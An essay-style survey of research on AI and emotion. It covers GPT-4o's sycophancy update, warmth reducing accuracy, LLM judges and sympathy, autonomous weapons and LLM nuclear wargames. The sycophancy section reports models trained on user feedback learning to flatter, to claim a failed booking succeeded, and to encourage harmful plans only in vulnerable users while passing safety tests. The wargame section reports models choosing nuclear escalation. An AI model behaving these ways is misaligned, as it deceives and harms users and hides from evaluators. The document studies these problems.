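A rating shows whether somebody liked an answer, but people can like bad advice. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

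OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The same thing can happen with the formula for mixing rewards in the driving experiment, where giving more weight to one signal leaves less for the others. OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The company also lists changes to the model's memory and fresher data as possible causes, and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

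Before the release, the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

This episode gives some support to relying on gut feeling, because experienced testers' hunches were a better guide than the numbers. But it is only one case, and the testers had noticed a change in tone without identifying it as sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and a suitable one might have caught the problem without relying on gut feeling.

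OpenAI's remedies include two common responses to this kind of failure. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, which gives expert judgement more power. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither statement reports whether these remedies work. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

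Collecting ratings later should help in some cases. A woman told that her business plan is brilliant may be delighted today and furious in a year, and only the later rating would count against the flattery. But many other things will have affected her business by then, and she may defend her decision because she has put so much into it. Users with the worst results may also have stopped using the product, so their ratings would be missing.

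### The cost of warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), the Oxford researchers Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether a pleasant manner itself makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself.

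The original models gave wrong answers between 4 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on all four tasks:

| Task | What it tests | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

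The warm models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. A model that originally made 20 mistakes in 100 answers would make about 27 in its warm version, or about 32 with sad users. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

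Several checks suggest that warmth caused the rise in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on one of the tests. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, their error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13. Simply telling the models to be warm also reduced accuracy, though less consistently.

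The study doesn't test affect signals directly, because the models learned from rewritten text and received no reward for pleasing anyone. But it does show a drawback of the manner that such rewards would probably encourage. The drawback was greatest with sad users, who may most need accurate advice and be most likely to reward comfort.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on the replies of skilled therapists, who know how to disagree kindly, but they tested neither idea. Good doctors deliver bad news warmly, so people can be both warm and accurate. The models may have learned to combine warmth with agreement because people often do so in written conversations.

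### Learning to produce the reaction

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice. A model that can tell its users apart has a more profitable option. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot that they feel well and want to stop taking their blood pressure tablets. Of these, 98 are independent-minded and two depend heavily on the chatbot's approval. With invented figures, its two possible replies do as follows:

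| Reply | Thumbs-up from independent users | Thumbs-up from dependent users | Chance of healthy blood pressure a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Talk to your doctor first" | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| "You know your body best" | 30% | 90% | 30% |

If the chatbot sends everyone to the doctor, it gets an expected 98 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 79.2 thumbs-up. If it flatters everyone, it gets only 31.2. But if it flatters just the two dependent users, it gets 98 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 = 80.2, the highest total. Those two prefer flattery, but it cuts their chance of healthy blood pressure from 90 to 30 percent. The average chance across all 100 users falls only from 90 to 88.8 percent, so someone who checked only the average would barely notice the harm.

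Williams, Carroll and colleagues found this pattern in experiments reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users simulated by other language models, retrained it on the conversations that earned especially good or bad feedback, and repeated the process. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, violence or theft. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, and these users rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than it had before training.

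In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users reacted badly to news of an error. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips, asking, for instance, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much with the therapist either, even when it was as much as 75 percent of the data. It could also make a harmful model score better on safety tests.

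The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some were unrealistic, so the results can't show how often real users would reward harmful advice. The models are also old and small by current standards, though the same problem appeared in a larger model with 27 billion parameters. The experiments do show that a model can find and exploit a small group of users without anyone intending it to, as long as developers reward approval and give the model enough information to recognise who will approve of what.

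Physical signals could create the same incentive. A car rewarded for keeping a real driver's pulse calm might learn to slow down before a bend, but it might also learn to play soothing music and hide the warning lights.

Paid raters offer some protection because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can't exploit that individual's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues in which training on raters' judgments led models to mislead raters about factual questions and code.

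Adding outcomes to the reward addresses the cause more directly. Suppose the blood pressure chatbot's reward depended equally on approval and on the patient's health a year later. With a dependent user, flattery would score (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, and the honest reply would score (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. The honest reply scores higher as long as approval makes up less than about 55 percent of the reward. Williams and colleagues did not test such a reward. It also needs a measurable outcome, such as blood pressure, and nobody could supply a similar figure for whether a woman should tell her dying father that his son is in prison.

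A human adviser who earns money by pleasing clients has much the same incentive as the chatbot. Sympathy or shame may stop her from exploiting a lonely client, which is a real advantage of advisers who feel. But confidence tricksters exploit people despite having feelings, and societies also restrain salespeople with rules, such as bans on commission for some kinds of advice. Similar rules could keep developers from rewarding a model for approval in matters such as medicine.

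### Whose reactions count

Even accurate, honest reactions differ from person to person. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty about emotional labels. Suppose ten people read the message "Fine, do what you want", and six label it angry and four resigned. With so few readers, the true split in the population could be quite different, and asking 1,000 more people would give a better estimate. But if the population really divides 60 to 40, asking more people won't produce a single right answer, and a program that reports "angry" with great confidence hides the disagreement.

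Inoshita concludes that people should have the final say over what their own emotions mean. This seems right as a default, since the person who wrote the message knows more about its context than any reader. But Barrett et al. point out that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that some have great difficulty putting emotions into words. The statistical argument is also about disagreement between onlookers, so it is a stronger argument against their authority than for the person's own.

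Current systems for reading emotion are accurate for white, middle-aged Western men but often do worse with women, other age groups and people from other cultures, according to Tretter (2024) in *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities?*. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) write in *Feeling Machines* that people in Japan tend to express emotion indirectly and avoid open displays of anger. A system trained on more expressive people might therefore mistake a furious customer in Tokyo for a calm one.

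Prejudice is a separate problem, and perfect measurement would make it worse. A delivery robot might learn from the pulses of pedestrians and security guards. If many of them tense up when a young Black man approaches, the robot will learn to treat him as a danger. The sensors would be working correctly, since these people really are alarmed. A pulse doesn't show whether the alarm is justified, but a person who has to explain her fear may notice that she has no good reason for it.

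Developers could compare predicted alarm with records of actual harm and discount the alarm where the two diverge. This would work best for events such as collisions, which people record in much the same way whoever is involved. Police records would be a worse check, because the prejudice that affects the alarm may also have influenced whom officers stopped.

Developers could also replace the average reaction with a separate model of each user. This would help with cultural differences, and the pulse studies suggest that it would improve measurement. But it would give the system the information it needs to identify users who are easy to manipulate. Williams and colleagues observe that personalisation gone wrong can look just like a hidden fault that appears only with certain users. A personal model is therefore safer when the system uses it to understand a user than when the system is rewarded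 for that user's approval.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law's preamble gives scientific reasons much like those of Barrett et al., including the systems' low reliability and the variation in expressions between cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in schools, where people can't easily refuse.

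The AI Act's ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. A company can't use a webcam to check whether its call-centre staff sound cheerful or look bored. A surgical robot that learned from surgeons' pulses might qualify for the safety exception, but its makers would have to show that safety was the real purpose. Tretter suggests a system that would warn military commanders when stress is likely to distort their judgement. The Act wouldn't cover that system because it exempts purely military ones.

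The ban doesn't cover ratings either, because a thumbs-up isn't biometric data. Developers in Europe can still train chatbots on the kind of signal that probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Another part of Article 5 prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. This could apply to a chatbot that encouraged its most dependent users to take drugs, but regulators would first have to discover that it treated those users differently.

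## Sympathy in court and compassion in war

An appeal judge settling a point of law should ignore how likeable the defendant is. A machine that had learned to respond to people's feelings might therefore do this job badly, and one without feelings might seem ideal. But many lawyers think that a good judge sometimes bends a rule to avoid an injustice, and needs some sympathy for the people involved to know when to do so.

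### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a slightly altered version of a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The judges had to decide whether prosecutors needed to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes and not just at the war effort.

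The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others read a ruling that specific direction was essential, which favoured reversal. Neither ruling was binding, though judges usually follow such rulings. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

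Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave it to GPT-4o, the most advanced language model when they began, and ran it 25 times on each of the four versions. The differences they report imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
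| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When the precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. Overall, the defendant's character did not significantly affect the model's or the students' decisions, but the judges were significantly harder on Vuković. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

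The evidence that the judges showed mercy is weak. The percentages are consistent with only ten judges in the first row, four of whom upheld the conviction, and seven in the second, all of whom upheld it. When the precedent favoured reversal, the judges treated the two men almost alike. They were twice as likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured him as when it was against him, which neither law nor mercy can explain. Posner and Saran think the small sample may explain this.

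Horvat's remorse may well have been legally relevant, too. A judge might take it as a sign that he had never intended to help anyone commit crimes, and intention can matter to guilt. Posner and Saran raise this possibility but note that no judge gave it as a reason. The judges didn't mention sympathy either, so their silence about intention is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them.

GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than the first row suggests. It still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, while the students upheld about 60 percent. Posner and Saran suspect that it tends to uphold convictions because most real appeals fail. It also worked from summaries, because the trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it to read in full.

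### Telling a model to consider sympathy

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. Its decisions still did not differ significantly between Horvat and Vuković. In one answer it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but wrote that such efforts "do not mitigate the severity of his actions". The effect of precedent disappeared, so the instruction changed the model's decisions without making them more merciful. Two other versions of the instruction, including one about remorse, gave similar results.

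The model read a well-known legal parable by Lon Fuller in which five judges disagree about trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. It predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time.

GPT-4o showed a sympathy effect under only one instruction. When asked as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been right, it agreed with Horvat's conviction more often than with Vuković's. Posner and Saran say this made the model more like the human judges, but the judges were easier on Horvat, so the effect they describe runs the opposite way.

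Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests on seven models, including GPT-4o at other settings. In 12, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Llama 4 Scout was easier on the sympathetic defendant, as was GPT-4.1 at one of two settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it read summaries, but by their own account the cues were only in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

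### A car crash and a cap on damages

A war-crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026) turned to a routine one in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment in which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 US federal judges about a car crash. A badly injured passenger was suing the friend who had been driving, and a court had put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

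The answer depended on where the case was heard. In Wyoming, a rule required the judge to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. Under South Dakota's looser standard, the judge had to work out which state was most closely connected with the case and use that state's law. The designers took this to be the state where both people had lived. The experiment also varied which of the two people deserved more sympathy.

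In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the designers considered correct, while the judges chose it 52 percent of the time. Sympathy for either person did not significantly affect the model's choices or the judges'. The judges' apparent mercy in the war-crimes case therefore did not recur in a group twice as large.

The judges seemed to dislike the cap. It was the correct result in 46 percent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 percent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, as one would expect if judges avoid a harsh result more readily when the law is vague. Posner and Saran add that South Dakota's standard may allow judges to choose the other state's law, in which case some of the supposed errors were lawful uses of discretion. Others may have been simple mistakes about where the passenger lived.

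Results for other models varied widely:

| Model | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always chose the state where both people had lived, whether or not the law required it. GPT-4o and the two Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did. Posner and Saran suggest that these models may have absorbed a common view that such caps are unjust. A model can apparently pick up something like a sense of injustice from text, but there was no sign that this overrode the law in the decisions of the two most capable models in the comparison.

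### Better law or less humanity

These experiments can be read as showing that the models apply the law better than the judges do. People can plan around rules only if courts apply them predictably, and a plaintiff's compensation shouldn't depend on which judge she gets. Posner and Saran mention a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted this so much better than the judges that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Many of the judges had also been weighing the seriousness of the charge, which the law required them to ignore.

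The other reading comes from legal realism, which holds that judges often depart from the rules for moral or practical reasons, and that this makes the law tolerable. Posner and Saran lean this way in *Judge AI*. They argue that GPT-4o can't be a better judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students are better judges. That conclusion seems hasty, because a student who can't run a trial or spot a lying witness may still apply a single precedent more faithfully than a judge does.

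The Kansas cap is a good test of the two readings. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down in 2019. Courts in several other states have also struck down similar caps. So the judges' dislike of it was not unusual, and a judiciary of GPT-5s might have kept applying it. But a supreme court gives its reasons in public and changes the law for everyone. A trial judge who quietly avoids the cap helps one injured woman, and the next injured woman may come before a judge who applies it.

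*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides better evidence of a real deficiency. It compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 experimental decisions. People balanced the rules against what seemed just. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy made them only somewhat less rigid. The models could therefore respond to considerations of justice, but they largely followed whichever side the instructions favored instead of weighing justice against the rules.

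*AI and the Law*, a summary of related research, describes a similar "empathy gap" in contracts. People sometimes give up a legal right, or even share a loss, when the other side falls on hard times. GPT-4o almost never shared losses and treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right. Someone who lends money to a struggling neighbour would probably want an adviser who at least suggested waiting for repayment.

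The law leaves judges wide discretion in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' own and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats this closeness as a sign of accuracy, but a machine can achieve it just by avoiding extremes. If three judges give 4, 6 and 11 years, their average is 7, and they miss it by 2.7 years on average, while a machine that always gives 8 years misses it by one. Its sentence would still be wrong if the judge who gave 4 years had noticed something important.

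Models can also show partiality when their instructions encourage it. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases. A personal statement from the defendant usually left the verdict unchanged, but on average it made 5 models more lenient and 15 harsher, sometimes because the simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt. The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics predicted leniency better than the statement did. The result shows that giving a machine human-like sympathies can also lead it to favour some people over others, but because these models were imitating partisan people, it doesn't show how they would decide without such a role.

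The public may be easier to satisfy than either reading suggests. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw decisions by a machine as less fair than decisions by a person. This gap disappeared if a person reviewed the machine's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank. A court could therefore look fair to most people while giving defendants almost none of the human attention that Susienka thinks they deserve.

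### Judges' moods

A judge's feelings about the defendant may at least relate to the case, but judges also bring unrelated moods to work. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) compared juvenile sentences in Louisiana with the results of a prominent college football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team unexpectedly lost. The effect came from judges who had studied at the team's university, and it fell mostly on Black defendants. The football results had no bearing on how serious the offences were, so this is good evidence that emotion distorted the sentences.

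*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites a more famous but less secure finding. In a study of Israeli parole boards, the chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65 percent after a food break to nearly zero before the next one. Critics have pointed out that the cases weren't heard in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session. Hunger is also a bodily state rather than an emotion, though it might affect decisions by making board members irritable.

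Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, set out what a machine loses and gains by lacking a judge's reactions. They compare how a risk-scoring program and a judge predict whether a defendant will reoffend:

program's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is the recorded information, such as age and past convictions. U is information available to the judge but not to the program, such as an expression of remorse. ε is noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner when it reveals little about him. The functions f and g describe how the program and the judge turn this information into predictions.

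Emotion can make a judge's prediction better or worse. Sympathy might lead her to notice real remorse, which would help her use U, while a bad mood after her football team loses only adds to ε. Removing emotion would remove some noise but perhaps some useful information too, and we would need to look at outcomes to know which matters more. A language model can read a written account of the defendant's remorse, so U is smaller for it than for a program that is given only a form.

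### Compassion, fear and revenge

People have made a similar argument about letting machines choose whom to kill in war. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that weapons without emotions would lack the compassion that can stop soldiers from killing civilians. Soldiers have also sometimes refused to fire on their own people, and a dictator with robots would not have to fear such a refusal.

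The report adds that a soldier can understand what people intend by identifying with them. In its example, a frightened mother runs towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might recognise her fear and the children's game, while a robot in the soldier's place might see only two armed figures and a third person running at it.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin replied in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) and related work that robots would also lack fear, anger and the desire for revenge. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could get him killed, but a robot could wait because its survival need not matter. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were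 nearly twice as likely to have done so. He argued that robots need only obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

Human Rights Watch's example of the mother and her children is weak because the robot's mistake is that it misidentifies what it sees. A system that could reliably tell toy guns from real ones, and a worried parent from an attacker, would avoid that mistake without feeling anything. Whether any system is reliable enough amid smoke and noise is a factual question that engineers can at least partly test.

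In a better example, the soldier recognises everything correctly and the law allows the shot. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". A robot that obeyed the law perfectly could have shot him. Arkin's comparison measures only violations of the law, so it wouldn't count the man's death as a loss.

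Designers could forbid a robot to fire on anyone who poses no immediate danger, and it would spare such people more consistently than soldiers do. But an army that wants to win is unlikely to choose that rule. Soldiers' compassion restrains killing that their commanders have authorised, so an army has little reason to build it into its machines. This objection is stronger than the claim that machines can't behave compassionately, and Human Rights Watch's point about dictators is a special case of it.

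Arkin didn't want to discard all emotion. He and Patrick Ulam designed a system in which a number representing guilt rises when an attack does more damage to civilians than the robot predicted. As the number passes thresholds, the robot loses the use of some weapons and eventually all of them. This simple functional emotion restrains the robot only after a mistake, so it doesn't protect the first victims.

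### Petrov and the five missiles

People often cite Stanislav Petrov as proof that a human should stay in charge of grave military decisions. On September 26, 1983, Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

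Petrov's account mixes feeling with reasoning. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999. He also reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would not begin with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new warning system. He later told the BBC that ground radar had shown no missiles, though it would have taken some minutes to confirm an attack.

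The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that on any given night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. If all we know is that the alarm went off, the odds are 10 to 1 against an attack. Suppose also that only 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing just five missiles then raises the odds against an attack 25-fold, to 250 to 1. A computer could do this calculation if its designers had thought to include it.

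Petrov was much less confident, and said afterwards that he had put the chances at about even. At even odds, the decision depends mainly on how bad each mistake would be. Confirming a false attack could have led Soviet leaders to start a nuclear war. Dismissing a real one would have left them less time to retaliate, but confirming it wouldn't have stopped the missiles. Dread of causing a war may have helped him give that risk its proper weight. Fear also nearly stopped him from acting at all, and he told the BBC that at first he couldn't move.

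Petrov's gut feeling was probably not the trained intuition that Kahneman and Klein describe, because nobody had practised on real nuclear attacks. But he had an engineer's knowledge of the equipment, and may have sensed that something was wrong before he could say what. The case is therefore good evidence for having someone who can doubt a machine's report for reasons the machine lacks, but much weaker evidence that the doubt has to come from feeling. Petrov also had no power to launch missiles, so his superiors might have avoided war even if he had confirmed the attack.

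### Language models in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, played 21 games. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

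Every game included nuclear threats or displays by at least one side, and in 95 percent of games both sides made them. Using the weapons was a further step. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, and reached these levels:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
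|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one without notifying the opponent. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen very dangerous actions, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

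GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A military that had tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost every such game against the other models.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of actions. By contrast, both sides made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

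A lack of fear might explain the models' escalation in Payne's games, but Payne didn't measure anything like an emotion vector. In one game, Claude described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched an expanded nuclear campaign, arguing that its rivals would exploit any retreat. Like Damasio's patient Elliot, it could state the danger without acting on it. But GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline looks more like desperation than calm, and Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggests that either having or lacking a fear-like or desperate state could make a model behave badly.

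The design of the games may also explain part of the result. Some scenarios included a warning that a country would lose its allies if it backed down, and the leaders had assigned personalities, including one who was supposed to be unpredictable. Payne didn't have people play the same games, so we can't tell from the results how much more aggressive the models were than people would have been. But he cites an earlier study of a simulated US-China crisis in which models were more aggressive than national security experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language might make models more restrained.

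### Why governments want human control

A government could insist on human control of military decisions because machines make mistakes, because somebody must be accountable for a death, or because only a person can feel what killing means. Official documents have mostly given the first two. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and one of its stated aims is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The countries that discuss such weapons under a United Nations convention agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

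In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control". Neither wording mentions compassion, and somebody worried only about computer errors could accept both.

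That month, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to keep humans in control of AI, military or not. He gave a clearer reason, warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. This fear of losing control would be just as serious if the machines had feelings.

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons, but the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). This leaves the military to decide whether humans stay in control, though the government may object only to a company setting its rules and have no intention of removing people from decisions to kill.

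*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Two countries could therefore sign an arms control agreement in good faith and still be unable to rely on their AI models to give advice that complies with it.

How an officer needs to be involved in a decision to kill depends on why human control is wanted. To catch errors, she needs time and a source of information other than the machine, such as Petrov's knowledge of the satellites and the radar. To be accountable, she needs real power to refuse, or she will only take the blame. To show compassion, she also needs to know something about the people she may kill, which she can't learn from a list of coordinates. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target is involved, but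 she can't do any of these things well.

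## Trust earned through a tested record

Nuclear crises are too rare for a machine to build up a record of handling them, but many medical decisions come up thousands of times a day. A good record on those decisions might justify relying on the machine whatever goes on inside it, just as passengers rely on a bus that always comes on time without asking how its engine works.

### Computational reliabilism

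Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe two ways to justify relying on an AI system. One is transparency, which means showing how a program reached its result. In their example, a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. An analysis showed that the classification depended mainly on his marital status, relationship and education, and not, as one might have suspected, on his ethnicity or country of origin.

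Transparency has limits. The tool that explains a program may itself be wrong or biased, so it seems to need a second tool to explain it, and so on. An explanation also doesn't show that the result is correct. A program might report that it classed a mole as a melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres wide, but the mole could still be harmless.

The other way is computational reliabilism. On this view, people can be justified in believing a program's outputs because a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can see how the program works. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of evidence for reliability:

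- **Technical performance.** The program makes few errors, and its developers have tested it by methods that suit its purpose.
- **Scientific practice.** The program and its data reflect sound science, as when developers train a medical program on reputable journals.
- **Debate.** Other researchers have examined the results and argued about them.

For example, a system from BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system became more cautious about recommending it to those patients. This made the result more dependable without anyone having to look inside the system.

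On this view, an algorithm is reliable if it consistently produces outputs of scientific value "more often than not". That bar is too low for grave decisions, since a program that was right about 51 of every 100 patients would seem to pass. But there is no agreed higher bar. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asks whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy is good enough for a program that detects sepsis, and says, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

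Durán and Pozzi themselves raise a difficult case, in which a cancer diagnosis program that usually agrees with human oncologists tells a patient with cancer that she is healthy. The program is still reliable under computational reliabilism, and they ask whether doctors are still entitled to rely on it. One miss in a thousand patients is no reason to stop if doctors working alone miss more. But the doctors should find out what kind of case it was, because if she was the only patient with a particular rare cancer, the program's record for that cancer is one failure in one attempt.

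### Performance and concern

A record shows how well a program has performed, but not whether the program cares about anyone, so a good record can't satisfy people who think trust requires goodwill. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a friend who keeps our secrets. Her record of keeping them would look the same whether she cared about us or only feared getting into trouble.

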